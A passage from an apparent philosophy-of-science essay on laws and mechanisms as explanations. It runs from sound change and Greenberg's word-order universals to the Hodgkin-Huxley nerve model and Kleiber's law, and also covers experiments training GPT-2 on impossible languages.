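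Lass seems right that Grimm's law doesn't explain the change he asks about, since the law describes that change. But his conclusion is too strong unless an explanation must show that the event had to happen. The mayor's syphilis helps explain his paresis even though most people with untreated syphilis never develop it. Similarly, ease of pronunciation may help explain why Americans turned the t in "butter" into a tap, although most British speakers kept the t.

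Linguists also know a good deal about how changes spread. *The role of African Americans in Philadelphia sound change* distinguishes children, who learn their parents' speech almost without error, from adults, who pick up features of other people's speech less accurately. Because the city is highly segregated, African American and white Philadelphians have mostly influenced each other's speech as adults. This helps explain why the typical African American speakers in the study use one vowel where the traditional white accent has two, in words like "mad" and "sad". This causal explanation doesn't depend on a law about vowels.

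Lass's point about prediction still holds. *One Hundred Years of Sound Change in Philadelphia* used recordings of 379 people born between 1888 and 1991. The vowels in "house" and "go" had been moving forward in the mouth, but they began to move back among people born after 1940. We can look for social reasons for the reversal, but no one could have predicted it from the vowels' earlier movement. *Statistics in Phonetics* (2024) still lists as an open question why a sound change happens at some times and not at others.

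### Why merged sounds stay merged

Linguists are willing to rule out one kind of change. When two sounds have completely merged, speakers cannot separate them again by linguistic means. Verner's law led to such a merger. The d in Gothic *fadar* came from t, while other Gothic d's came from dh. A Gothic child heard d in both cases and could not tell from the surrounding speech which words had once had which sound.

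Lange regards the rule that mergers cannot be undone as a constraint, like the conservation of energy. A language has no memory, as he puts it, so two communities that speak identically now must be open to the same changes, however different their pasts. He thinks that, as with energy, going through the known causes one by one would give the wrong reason, because the lack of memory explains why none of them can undo a merger. The lack of memory would also hold if people had quite different preferences about how to speak.

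In one apparent counterexample, eighteenth-century writers reported that "line" and "loin" sounded the same, yet English speakers now distinguish them. Lange, a philosopher, draws on linguists' work to explain such reversals in two ways. In a near merger, some speakers still pronounce the sounds differently, though perhaps too slightly for others to notice, and children can learn the difference from them. Alternatively, people who never merged the sounds may have moved in from elsewhere. These explanations resemble the neogrammarians' excuses, but linguists can test them when they have recordings. For the eighteenth century, they have to rely on less direct evidence.

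A merger in only one position can be easier to undo. German speakers pronounce the g in *Tag* ("day") as k, but they still say g in the plural, *Tage*. Yiddish speakers are usually thought to have gone through the same change and then restored the g in the singular, guided by other forms of the word. This fits Lange's reasoning, because their speech still contained the information needed to restore it. Spelling can preserve such information too. Southerners who say "pen" and "pin" alike could learn from a dictionary which vowel other people use, so the principle has to exclude writing as a means.

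Even with these limits, "cannot" may be a little too strong. Suppose 20 words had merged, and speakers later split them into two groups without regard to their history. If each word were equally likely to end up with either sound, speakers would restore the old arrangement about once in a million tries. With hundreds of words, this would practically never happen. This is a good explanation of why mergers last, and it doesn't depend on what makes speakers change their pronunciation, though it does depend on the causal fact that children learn to speak from the people around them.

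## Language universals and word-frequency laws

A sound law covers one group of speakers for a limited time. Linguists also make statements about all languages, and these come closer to Hempel's idea of a law. But such a statement may only summarize the facts without explaining them. As far as anyone knows, every spoken language has consonants, but this hardly explains why Welsh has them.

Generative grammarians, who follow an approach Noam Chomsky began in the 1950s, think they can give better explanations. They derive the sentences of a language from its rules, and they use principles that hold for all human languages to explain why it has rules of that kind. Chomsky calls whatever children bring to learning a language "universal grammar".

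### Structure dependence

One proposed principle is structure dependence: grammatical rules refer to how words group into phrases, not to where they come in the sequence. Suppose a child has heard "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" Two rules for making questions fit this pair:

- Move the first "is" to the front.
- Move the "is" of the main clause to the front.

The two rules give different questions for "The dog that is barking is hungry." The first gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which no English speaker says. To apply the second, we have to group the words as [the dog that is barking] [is] [hungry]. The first group is the subject, so the "is" inside it stays and the "is" after it moves to the front, which gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?"

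In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama had 30 children aged three to five ask a toy such questions. The children made many mistakes but never moved the wrong "is". A generative explanation of this has the form Hempel wanted. The law is that grammatical rules depend on structure, the condition is that the child has heard simple English questions, and it follows that the child will not adopt the first rule.

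The principle covers more than how English speakers ask questions. It also fits "The keys to the cabinet are missing", where the verb agrees with "keys" although "cabinet" is nearer. And it rules out languages that nobody has observed, such as one that forms questions by reversing the sentence. Chomsky argues that children must be born with the principle, because they rarely hear the sentences that would distinguish the two rules. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

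But children may be able to learn structure dependence. Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier (2011) had a statistical learning program select between grammars with and without phrases. After processing ordinary speech to a child, it selected a grammar with phrases, even though the speech didn't include the crucial questions. The program did need the ability to represent phrases. If children learn in a similar way, structure dependence is partly a result of learning, and we need to explain it as well as use it to explain other facts about language.

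### Whether a principle needs a cause

The psychologist George Miller thought that linguists and psychologists disagree about what an explanation is. *Cognitive Styles in Two Cognitive Sciences* (Myers, 2012) quotes his example of X-bar theory, which says that phrases of every type are built on the same plan around a main word. Miller wrote that a linguist who replaces a long list of rules with this one plan feels that he has explained something, while an experimental psychologist would see the theory, even if true, as one more fact to be explained.

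The linguist is satisfied in the way Friedman described, because there are fewer separate facts to accept. The psychologist wants to know what in people's heads makes them form phrases that way, or how it evolved. Shimon Edelman and Morten Christiansen complained in 2003 that linguists had not shown their constructs to be real in behaviour or in the brain.

One reply from generative linguists is that a grammar describes what speakers know, not what they do from moment to moment. As Myers puts the argument, mechanisms operate in time and a grammar doesn't, so it is a mistake to ask for the grammar's mechanism. The argument is correct but incomplete. Arithmetic doesn't operate in time either, and the fact that 3 × 4 = 12 can explain why a calculator displays 12, but only because somebody built the calculator to follow arithmetic. Likewise, a principle of grammar can explain what children say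 only if something in the children makes them follow it.

A second reply offers a deeper principle and a possible cause. In *Why Only Us* (2016), Robert Berwick and Chomsky trace structure dependence to an operation called Merge, which combines two items into a set. A set has no order, so {read, books} is the same as {books, read}. A sentence therefore has no first word for a rule to refer to until someone pronounces it. Berwick and Chomsky suggest that humans gained Merge through a small evolutionary change. The derivation is neat, but the evolutionary story has little direct evidence.

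Myers also mentions Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, a good theory that scientists rejected because it lacked a mechanism. It explained why the coasts of South America and Africa fit together, but most geologists didn't accept it until decades later, when they learned what could move a continent. Since the drift was itself a cause of the fit, the case shows that an explanation can be right before anyone knows the mechanism behind it, but not that an explanation can be right without there being one.

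Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Myers when they define nomological explanation, and they give the "laws" of universal grammar as an example. Myers describes linguistics as mainly nomological and psychology as mainly mechanistic, but his paper is about which kinds of explanation scientists prefer, and he doesn't try to show that either kind is better. He thinks studying mechanisms is fruitful for language too, and counts functionalists, who explain grammar by how people use it, among the linguists who study them.

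He also corrects the common misunderstanding that Chomsky infers universal grammar from the features languages share. Linguists who start from shared features mostly follow Joseph Greenberg. According to the US National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs*, they look for universals in a worldwide sample and explain them by what language is for and what people can say and understand.

### Greenberg's word orders

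In English, "to" comes before "Tokyo", so it is a preposition. In Japanese the equivalent word comes after, as in *Tōkyō ni*, and linguists call it a postposition. Greenberg (1963), in *Some Universals of Grammar*, compared this difference with the usual order of subject, verb and object in 30 languages:

| Usual order | Prepositions | Postpositions |
|---|---|---|
| Verb, subject, object (Welsh) | 6 | 0 |
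| Subject, verb, object (Thai) | 10 | 3 |
| Subject, object, verb (Japanese) | 0 | 11 |

Of the 30 languages in Greenberg's sample, 14 have postpositions, including all 11 verb-final languages. If the two features were unrelated, the chance that all 11 would have postpositions would be about 1 in 150,000. Greenberg knew of a few exceptions outside this sample, so he claimed only that verb-final languages have postpositions far more often than chance would predict. He stated other universals without exceptions. For example, in all 30 languages, the condition ("if it rains") normally comes before the conclusion ("we'll stay in").

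Greenberg wanted such a list to contain as few universals as possible, and he hoped to deduce them from a small number of general principles. But he thought linguists had to establish the generalizations first, because it would be embarrassing to find that one they had deduced from an attractive principle was false.

Linguists have since proposed several causes for the link between verbs and prepositions. One is that sentences are easier to process when the verb and the preposition are close together. In "looked at the old painting", they are next to each other. "Looked the old painting at" separates them by three words, but "the old painting at looked" puts them next to each other again. So prepositions suit languages in which the verb comes before its object, and postpositions suit languages in which it comes after.

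Another possible cause is historical change. In some languages, a verb meaning "give" has turned into a word meaning "for". If speakers put verbs before objects, the new word starts out before its noun, so it becomes a preposition. On this account, the two orders match because one developed from the other, and nothing has to keep them matched afterwards. If processing is the cause, a mismatch should continue to make sentences harder to process, and speakers should tend to remove it.

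### Testing 191 universals

The figure of 1 in 150,000 holds only if the 30 languages are independent, but languages resemble their relatives and neighbours. French, Spanish and Italian all have prepositions, as Latin did, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence.

Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, tested 191 proposed universals of the form "if a language has X, it has Y". Their data came from Grambank, a database of 195 grammatical features in 2,430 languages. They tested whether Y predicts X, first on its own and then in a model that corrects for where each language is spoken and for its place on a family tree of the world's languages. The tests supported 174 of the universals without this correction and 89 with it.

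They then asked whether the two features had changed together. In one model, a language gains or loses postpositions at the same rate whatever its verb order. In the other, the rate depends on the verb order. The second model did clearly better for 60 of the 89:

| Type of universal | What it links | Tested | Supported in both analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A rarer feature to a commoner one of the same kind | 30 | 24 |
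| Narrow word order | One word order to another | 65 | 24 |
| Broad word order | A word order to some other feature | 72 | 8 |
| Other | Mostly two features of word forms | 24 | 4 |

One hierarchical universal that survived is that if verbs agree with their objects, they also agree with their subjects. Greenberg's link between verb-final order and postpositions also survived. Sweeping claims, such as his proposal that a language with only suffixes has postpositions, did badly. Many of the original claims were based on small, often Eurasian samples, but this did not affect whether they survived.

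So most of the proposed universals were probably side effects of shared history, or too weak to detect. The 60 are better candidates for laws, since languages in different families have repeatedly moved towards the same combinations. That gives us some reason to expect the same combinations in a language nobody has described. But the result depends somewhat on the family tree. When Verkerk and colleagues controlled only for which family each language belongs to, 67 of the 89 held. They also say they can't distinguish between the possible causes with their analysis, since both the processing account and the historical one predict that languages will move towards matching orders.

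### The case against universals

Evans and Levinson (2009), in *The myth of language universals*, argued that almost nothing is true of all languages except trivialities. They took a list of features that psychologists had called uncontroversially universal and found counterexamples to each. Riau Indonesian, for example, uses neither a fixed word order nor case endings to distinguish subjects from objects. Classical Tamil expressed "not" by leaving out the tense marking, though linguists had supposed that every language expresses it by adding something to the sentence.

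Rare exceptions are easy to miss. If one language in a thousand lacks some feature, a random sample of 500 has about a 60% chance of containing none of the exceptions. Today's 7,000 or so languages are probably less than 2% of those that people have ever spoken. This is a good reason to doubt that a universal has no exceptions, but a much weaker reason to doubt a strong tendency. Evans and Levinson accept that such tendencies exist and explain them as good solutions to problems that all speakers face. For example, people assert things more often than they deny them, so it is efficient to mark the denial, and an extra word is harder to overlook than a missing one.

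Evans and Levinson object to generative principles for a different reason. In English, "John saw him" can't mean that John saw himself, and generative linguists derived this from a general principle about pronouns. In Old English and many other languages, a sentence like "He saw him" can have that meaning. A defender may answer that such a language has an ordinary pronoun and a reflexive one that happen to sound the same. Evans and Levinson complain that this answer assumes the principle it is meant to protect. The neogrammarians' appeals to analogy and borrowing raised the same problem, and like them, the second pronoun needs independent evidence.

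Generative linguists reply that languages can look different on the surface and still share an underlying structure. *Against taking linguistic diversity at "face value"* (2009) argues this from Tlingit and Warlpiri, two unrelated languages that look very unlike English. The reply is reasonable in principle, since Newton's laws also cover motions that look quite different. But physicists largely agree on what would count as evidence against Newton's laws, and Evans and Levinson are right that linguists have no comparable agreement about universal grammar.

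### Words for relatives

English speakers call both their mother's mother and their father's mother "grandmother", while Swedish speakers use a different word for each. In Kayardild, an Australian language, one word covers your mother and her sisters, and a different word covers your father's sisters. There are more than 10 billion ways to sort just siblings, parents, parents' siblings and cousins into categories, and people use very few of them.

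In *Kinship Categories Across Languages Reflect General Communicative Principles*, Charles Kemp and Terry Regier (2012) tried to explain why languages have the kinship systems they do. They scored several hundred actual systems and a huge number of invented ones for simplicity and informativeness. A system is simple if a few short rules define its terms. It is informative if a listener who hears a term can tell which relative the speaker means. If a term leaves the listener with $n$ equally likely relatives, the missing information is $\log_2 n$ bits. For the four grandparents, a single word "grandparent" leaves 2 bits missing, the English pair "grandmother" and "grandfather" leaves 1, and the four Swedish words leave none. Kemp and Regier gave more weight to relatives whom people need to mention more often.

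No kinship system can do best on both measures, because extra distinctions need extra rules. Kemp and Regier found that most actual systems are close to the best available trade-offs, and concluded that languages tend to change in ways that make communication more efficient. They also used this to explain why languages split grandparents into categories more often than they split grandchildren. Their reason was that everybody has had grandparents, while some people never have grandchildren.

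Lange points out that this is a causal explanation of which systems exist, and that it leaves open why no system is both simpler and more informative than the best ones. Pressure towards efficiency can't explain this, because even unlimited pressure wouldn't produce such a system. Lange answers that facts about human families, such as everyone having two biological parents, limit which systems are possible. If people reproduced by splitting in two like bacteria, the limits would be different. For linguists these facts are constraints, since they would hold even if languages had no tendency to become more efficient.

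Lange is right that the questions are different, though the limit depends on causes somewhat more than the example suggests. Informativeness depends on how often people need to mention each relative, which depends partly on who lives with whom. If people lived with their cousins and rarely spoke of their grandparents, the same terms would get different scores, and the best trade-offs would change.

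Both systems are nearly optimal, so neither explanation accounts for why Swedish speakers have four words where English speakers have two. Kemp and Regier thought explaining such differences would require more specific causes, such as local patterns of marriage and residence.

### Zipf's law

In a million words of American English that researchers at Brown University collected in the 1960s, "the" occurs about 70,000 times, "of" about 36,400 times and "and" about 28,900 times. The linguist George Zipf had noticed that a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank:

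$$
f(r) \approx \frac{C}{r}
$$

With $C = 70{,}000$, the law predicts 35,000 occurrences of the second most common word and 23,300 of the third, so it fits "of" well and "and" less well. The 1,000th most common word should occur about 70 times. Similar curves fit texts in many languages.

Under Zipf's law, a word occurs once, rather than twice or more, if $C/r$ is between 1 and 2, which means that its rank is between $C/2$ and $C$. So about half of the different words in a text should occur only once, which is roughly what people find. This helps explain why language learners keep running into new words. Some researchers also use the law to explain how language models' errors shrink as the models grow. But the law can't explain why word frequencies have this pattern, since it is a description of the pattern.

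Zipf explained the law as a compromise between speakers, who would save effort by using a few words for everything, and listeners, who would prefer a separate word for each meaning. In 1957 George Miller showed that much the same law arises without any speakers or listeners. In his example, a monkey hits 26 letter keys and a space bar at random, each with probability 1/27, and whatever comes between two spaces counts as a word.

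There are 26 one-letter words, which take ranks 1 to 26. There are 676 two-letter words, at ranks 27 to 702, and each is 27 times rarer than a one-letter word because the monkey has to hit one more correct key. Every extra letter therefore makes a word 27 times rarer and pushes its rank up by a factor of about 26. The frequency falls roughly as

$$
f(r) \propto r^{-\log 27/\log 26} \approx r^{-1.01},
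$$

which is almost exactly Zipf's law.

People don't choose words this way. The monkey's one-letter words are all equally common, while English "a" is far more common than "O". A closer look at the frequencies can therefore rule out the monkey, but the law alone can't. Other processes can also produce such a law. In 1955, Herbert Simon derived a similar one by assuming that the more often a word has already appeared, the more likely a writer is to reuse it. So we can infer very little about what produced a text from the fact that it obeys Zipf's law.

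### Statistical laws as explanations

Gabriel Altmann and Reinhard Köhler thought that linguists could explain things only with laws, and that these laws would have to be statistical. They accepted that a curve fitted to data explains nothing. To count as a law, the curve had to follow from more general assumptions and pass tests in many languages.

Altmann's best-known example started from an observation by Paul Menzerath that longer words tend to have shorter syllables. Let $x$ be the number of syllables in a word and $y$ their average length in sounds. Altmann assumed that a given percentage increase in $x$ produces a proportional percentage decrease in $y$:

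$$
\frac{dy}{y} = -b\,\frac{dx}{x}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = a x^{-b}.
$$

If one-syllable words average 3 sounds and $b$ is 0.25, the syllables of a four-syllable word should average about 2.1 sounds. Researchers have found similar patterns at other levels. For example, longer sentences tend to have shorter clauses. This gives the law some of the unifying power that Friedman and Kitcher looked for. But the assumption nearly restates the result, and researchers have to estimate $a$ and $b$ again for each set of data.

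Köhler tried to explain why such laws hold. In his theory, vocabulary size and the length, frequency and number of meanings of words depend on each other, and each relation reflects a need of the language's users. People shorten the words they use often, as when "refrigerator" became "fridge", because it saves effort. The need to be understood limits how much they shorten them.

Hempel had objected to explanations of this sort in general, because a need doesn't explain the particular way people meet it when they could have met it in another way. Speakers could also save effort by speaking faster, for example. Köhler answered by adding the assumption that a language regulates itself, so that changes that serve its speakers' needs tend to last. This seems the right kind of answer, but the explanation then depends on a causal process of variation and selection. Linguists need evidence of that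 process as well as equations that fit, because Miller's monkey also uses its short words most often, even though it has no need to save effort.

### Training models on impossible languages

In a commentary on Evans and Levinson, Heidi Waterfall and Shimon Edelman suggested that some forms are common because they are easier to learn. To find out why languages share a feature, it would help to change only that feature and see whether people can still learn the language. Researchers cannot raise children on an invented language, but they can train neural networks on one. Chomsky, however, has said that language models learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones, and that we can therefore learn nothing about human language from them.

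Julie Kallini and colleagues tested Chomsky's claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained small versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on different alterations of about 100 million words of English. In some, they shuffled or reversed the words. In another, they put the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural four words after the verb, as in "She water her small red roses -s". This rule violates structure dependence because it relies on counting words. The models learned ordinary English most efficiently and did worst on random shuffles. They did only slightly worse with the counting rule than with ordinary English.

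The shuffles are weak evidence. When each sentence is scrambled at random, word order no longer helps to predict the next word, so any learner would make more errors. A fixed, reversible scramble is a fairer test, because an ideal learner could undo it. Tim Hunter (2025) raised a problem with the counting rule. Kallini and colleagues compared it with ordinary English, where the marker is right next to the verb. The models may have learned English better only because connections between neighbouring words are easier to learn. A test of structure dependence should compare the counting rule with a language whose marker is equally far from the verb but at the end of a phrase.

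Later experiments gave conflicting results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, used 12 languages and found that GPT-2 mostly but not perfectly separated real languages from impossible versions of them. They also rearranged noun phrases into some orders that occur in the world's languages and some that don't. The models predicted text equally well in both, but they generalized better to new phrases in the orders that occur. Imry Ziv and colleagues (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tried more languages and more kinds of alteration. In most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible version as easily as the real one, and no measure they tried separated the two groups.

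Tianyang Xu and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing Greenberg's universals, in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* They made versions of English and Japanese in which some word orders no longer matched the rest, such as English with postpositions. Language models often learned these versions more slowly, but on some measures they eventually did about as well as on the originals. This suggests that a general preference for consistent patterns could produce part of what Greenberg found, without any innate grammar.

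The disagreements probably come partly from what each group changed and how it measured learning. A model can do well on one measure, such as speed, final error or generalization to new phrases, and badly on another. It is also hard to know which languages are impossible for people, since a language that nobody speaks may just never have had the chance to develop.

Even if language models learned real languages no more easily than invented ones, this wouldn't show that people have an innate grammar. Ease of processing could still explain word order in human languages. That explanation relies on the burdens of planning a sentence while speaking it and holding half of one in memory while waiting for the verb, which a model that reads text doesn't have.

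## Laws and mechanisms in biology and psychology

Linguists established Greenberg's word-order regularities first and are still trying to explain them. Robert Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, argues that all of psychology's laws need explaining too, and notes that psychologists usually call them "effects". In the McGurk effect, for example, people watch lips forming "ga" while a loudspeaker plays "ba", and most adults hear "da". Calling this the McGurk effect doesn't explain why people hear a sound that nobody played, because the term only names the phenomenon.

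Cummins compares such laws to Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen gives off:

$$
\lambda = 3645.6\,\frac{n^2}{n^2-4}, \qquad n = 3, 4, 5, \dots
$$

With $n = 3$, the formula gives 6,562 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), and physicists find a red line at that wavelength. The line confirms the formula, but the formula doesn't explain why hydrogen gives off light of that wavelength. Defenders of the DN model have looked for what distinguishes such formulas from laws that do explain. Cummins suspects that nothing does, and that all laws only describe what happens.

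Cummins thinks people miss this because they confuse explaining with predicting. Sailors predicted the tides from tables for centuries, and he says Newton's explanation of the tides didn't improve their predictions. Conversely, we understand why a falling leaf swirls but can't predict its path.

Cummins calls the laws of psychology "laws *in situ*", meaning that they hold for one kind of system because of how it is built. In the case of the liver, for example, we want to know how its parts produce its effects, rather than have an axiomatic theory of it. *Mechanisms, ceteris paribus laws and covering-law explanation* (Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten, 2018) similarly explains ceteris paribus laws by the arrangements of parts, called nomological machines, that give rise to them.

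Effects can also be evidence about a mechanism. Suppose one machine multiplies by repeated addition and another by the method children learn at school. Both give the right answers, but the first takes twice as long to work out 24 × 7 as 12 × 7, while the second takes about the same time for both. The timing is evidence of how each machine works, even though it doesn't matter to someone who only wants the product.

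The McGurk effect can explain why someone hears a particular syllable, though Cummins is right about what it leaves unexplained. Suppose Anna hears "da" when the recorded sound is "ba". She can infer from the effect that the lips on the screen were a cause, and that she would have heard "ba" with her eyes shut. This is like using the gas law to explain why her balloon popped. Siegel and Craver make the same point about models on which people see by combining signals from the eye with expectations from past experience, following Bayes' rule for revising probabilities. Such a model can help explain why John sees a green circle, but not why his visual system roughly follows Bayes' rule.

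### The Hodgkin-Huxley model

Philosophers have argued at length about whether a famous model of the nerve impulse explains anything. The inside of a resting nerve cell is typically 60 to 70 millivolts more negative than the outside. During an impulse, the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts and then falls back. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied this in a giant nerve fibre of the squid, using a device called a voltage clamp. They set the voltage across the fibre's membrane to a chosen level and measured the current needed to keep it there. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, summarized the results in this equation:

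$$
I = C\frac{dV}{dt} + \bar g_K n^4 (V - V_K) + \bar g_{Na} m^3 h (V - V_{Na}) + \bar g_l (V - V_l)
$$

Here $I$ is the current through a patch of membrane, and $V$ is how far the voltage is from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor. The other terms are the currents carried by potassium, sodium and a small leak of other ions.

Each of these three terms follows Ohm's law, multiplying a conductance (how easily the ions get through) by a driving force. The driving force is the difference between the actual voltage and the voltage at which that ion has no net flow. The Nernst equation relates this no-flow voltage to the ion's concentrations inside and outside the cell. If potassium is 20 times as concentrated inside as outside, its net flow stops when the inside is about 75 millivolts (25 × ln 20) below the outside.

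These laws don't imply how the conductances change, so Hodgkin and Huxley fitted that part to their data. The variables $n$, $m$ and $h$ range from 0 to 1 and determine what share of the maximum conductance is available. For potassium,

$$
\frac{dn}{dt} = \alpha(1-n) - \beta n,
$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend only on the voltage (at a given temperature). In one fibre at rest, $\alpha$ was 0.21 and $\beta$ was 0.70 per millisecond, so $n$ settled at 0.21 / 0.91 ≈ 0.23. When they raised the voltage by 25 millivolts, the rates became 0.90 and 0.43, and $n$ rose to about 0.68. The fourth power of $n$ therefore rose from about 0.003 to 0.21, which means that potassium got through more than 70 times as easily.

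They used a fourth power because the conductance is slow to start rising but falls without a delay. A fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but they didn't think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

They then used the equations to calculate what a fibre does without the clamp, and changed nothing to make the results fit. To find how fast an impulse travels, they guessed a speed and solved the equations step by step. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage went towards infinity, and they tried again. They arrived at 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. They also calculated the shape of the impulse, the stimulus needed to start one, and the short period afterwards when the fibre is harder to excite. One clear failure was that the calculated potassium exchange was too large, which they could not satisfactorily explain.

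### Weber and Craver on the model

In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, Craver (2008) calls this model of the nerve impulse an "apparent dream case of covering-law explanation". Scientists can deduce features of the impulse from laws and particular conditions, as Hempel wanted. Craver and Marcel Weber disagree about whether this deduction explains the impulse.

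Weber (2006), in *Causes without Mechanisms*, argues that the Hodgkin-Huxley model is explanatory, even though Hodgkin and Huxley fitted part of it to data and made some false assumptions about mechanisms. He relies on two of Woodward's criteria. The model's generalizations are invariant, meaning that they continue to hold under some interventions. The model is also modular, meaning that we can disrupt one part without changing the rest. For example, the poison tetrodotoxin stops the sodium current, but the equation for potassium still holds.

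Weber also defends the view that biological explanations get their force from physics and chemistry. The published version, *Causes without Mechanisms* (2008), says only that this is, in a sense, true of the model.

Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* compares Hodgkin and Huxley's equations to Ptolemy's system of circles, which astronomers used to predict where planets would appear without knowing what moved them. Ohm's law doesn't imply that sodium should pass through the membrane more easily when the voltage rises. Hodgkin and Huxley imagined charged particles moving inside the membrane, but warned that the equations' success was no evidence for this mechanism. They said the agreement with experiment didn't show that their equations were more than "an empirical description" of the changes in permeability, and that very different equations would probably have worked as well.

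According to Craver, scientists could explain the impulse only after they discovered ion channels, proteins that change shape with the voltage and let particular ions through. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* notes that the 1952 papers never mention channels. Between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists at meetings of the Biophysical Society still asked speakers who used the word "channel" to declare that it implied nothing about a mechanism.

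Craver adds that an equation alone doesn't distinguish causes from effects, since we can rearrange it to put any variable on the left. This is true, but Hodgkin and Huxley also did experiments. With the voltage clamp, they set the voltage themselves and saw the conductance change. They also reduced the sodium outside the fibre until the sodium current reversed, and the current still followed the same course over time. This was evidence that the conductance depends on the voltage and not on the current.

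Soon after their warning, Hodgkin and Huxley wrote that simple changes in permeability are "a sufficient explanation" of the many phenomena they had calculated. This is consistent with the warning, because the changes in permeability explain the impulse even though the equations don't explain the changes themselves. So the formula for potassium conductance helps explain the impulse but also needs explaining. Craver accepts part of this, since he grants that what Hodgkin and Huxley knew about ions and membranes gave them a partial explanation of the impulse.

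Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, thinks Hodgkin and Huxley left out the molecular details on purpose. To see how molecules produce an impulse, we need only assume that the membrane has many separate gates, each either open or closed, and that the voltage affects how likely each is to open. One gate opens and closes at random, but thousands together produce a smooth current.

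In 1980 Fred Sigworth and Erwin Neher recorded the currents through single sodium channels and found such random steps. When they added up several hundred recordings, the total resembled the current of a whole cell. They could do this without knowing how a channel is built, so Levy seems right that the explanation of the impulse didn't have to wait for those details. But the details help explain why a gate responds to voltage. The potassium channel has four subunits, which fits the fourth power, though the subunits don't move across the membrane as Hodgkin and Huxley had imagined.

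### Kleiber's law

In 1932 the physiologist Max Kleiber compared how much energy animals of different sizes use at rest. His results led to the rule that metabolic rate $B$ grows as the three-quarter power of body mass $M$:

$$
B \propto M^{3/4}
$$

An animal with 16 times the mass therefore uses about 8 times the energy. Earlier physiologists had expected a power of 2/3, because animals lose heat through their skin and a body's surface grows more slowly than its volume. A power of 2/3 would give 6.3 times the energy.

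Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the three-quarter power in 1997 from the way blood vessels branch. They assumed that the vessels reach every part of the body, that the smallest ones (capillaries) are the same size in all mammals, and that evolution has minimized the work of pumping blood. For large vessels, the last assumption implies that the branches have the same total cross-sectional area as the vessel they came from.

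Suppose one mammal has 8 times as many capillaries as another. Each capillary delivers the same amount, so the first mammal can use 8 times the energy. Its vessels together have 8 times the cross-section, and to reach 8 times as many places in three dimensions, they must also be about twice as long. It therefore holds 8 × 2 = 16 times as much blood, and if blood is the same fraction of every mammal's body, it has 16 times the mass.

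This would explain why the regularity holds, using facts that are also relevant to other things, such as the width of arteries. But the calculation is exact only for infinitely large networks. In 2008 Van Savage, Eric Deeds and Walter Fontana calculated that the model gives a power of about 0.81 over the actual range of mammal sizes.

The data don't clearly support a single power either. Craig White and Roger Seymour (2003) got about 2/3 for mammals after correcting for body temperature and leaving out groups such as cattle and their relatives, whose long digestion makes them hard to measure at rest. Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues (2010) found that the power increases with size among mammals, so estimates depend on which mammals researchers include. The original network model doesn't reproduce this increase. John DeLong and colleagues (2010) found a power of about 1 for protists (mostly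 single-celled organisms such as amoebae) and well above 1 for bacteria. Kleiber's law is still a useful approximation for mammals, but there probably isn't one exact power to explain.

### Are there laws in biology?

John Beatty argued in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (1995) that biology has no laws of its own, because any generalization about living things either follows from mathematics, physics and chemistry or describes something that evolution happened to produce. Mendel's rule that a parent passes on each of its two copies of a gene with equal probability describes an arrangement that evolution produced and can undo. In house mice, for example, some males pass on one version of a stretch of chromosome to over 90% of their offspring. Beatty also thought that two populations under the same conditions could evolve differently, because different mutations happen to arise.

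Sober replied in 1997 that a law may lie behind such a generalization. Suppose Mendel's rule evolved because certain conditions held. Then the statement "if those conditions hold, Mendel's rule will evolve" could be a law even though the rule itself isn't. If chance plays a part, the law would give only a probability. Fisher's argument about the sex ratio shows that biologists can sometimes state the conditions. But Sober thinks many such statements are mathematical truths, so they lack the empirical content that Hempel wanted. In other cases nobody can list the conditions, which is the same difficulty as with ceteris paribus laws.

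Woodward replies in *Law and Explanation in Biology* and *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* that biologists can explain things without laws in the traditional sense, just as we can explain how far a spring stretches without one. If a plant breeder crosses an $Aa$ plant with an $aa$ plant instead of another $Aa$, the expected share of $aa$ offspring rises from a quarter to a half. Mendel's rule holds under such interventions, so it helps explain her results, even if evolution could have produced a different rule. This is a good answer for the breeder, but Beatty's point still matters if we want to know why inheritance follows Mendel's rule at all.

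### Three tests for a regularity

One test is whether a regularity survives interventions. The McGurk effect does, because when experimenters change the lip movements people see, people hear something else. "High tide follows low tide" fails the test because, as Siegel and Craver point out, if we could prevent a low tide without disturbing anything else, the next high tide would still come. So low tide doesn't explain high tide. Kleiber's law is hard to test this way, because nobody can make a mouse 16 times heavier without changing anything else. Fattening an animal is a poor substitute, since fat uses less energy than most other tissue.

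We can also test whether a regularity holds outside the range of the data used to find it. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to clamped fibres, then successfully used them to calculate impulses in unclamped ones. Kleiber's law fitted poorly when biologists applied it to bacteria. But passing this test isn't enough to make a regularity an explanation. Balmer found his formula from four visible lines of hydrogen, and it also gave the right wavelengths for ultraviolet lines, although nobody yet knew why hydrogen had any of them. Zipf's law also fits many texts besides those used to find it.

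The third test is whether the regularity follows from something more general. In 1913 Niels Bohr derived Balmer's formula from a model in which an atom's electron can have only certain energies. The 4 in the formula is the square of 2, the number of the energy level the electron drops to. Drops to other levels give other sets of lines. Such a derivation explains the regularity if its premises are close enough to the truth, and it can also show where the regularity will fail. Bohr's reasoning applies to atoms with a single electron, so physicists had no reason to expect Balmer's formula to fit ordinary helium, which has two.

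## Explaining a single output of a neural network

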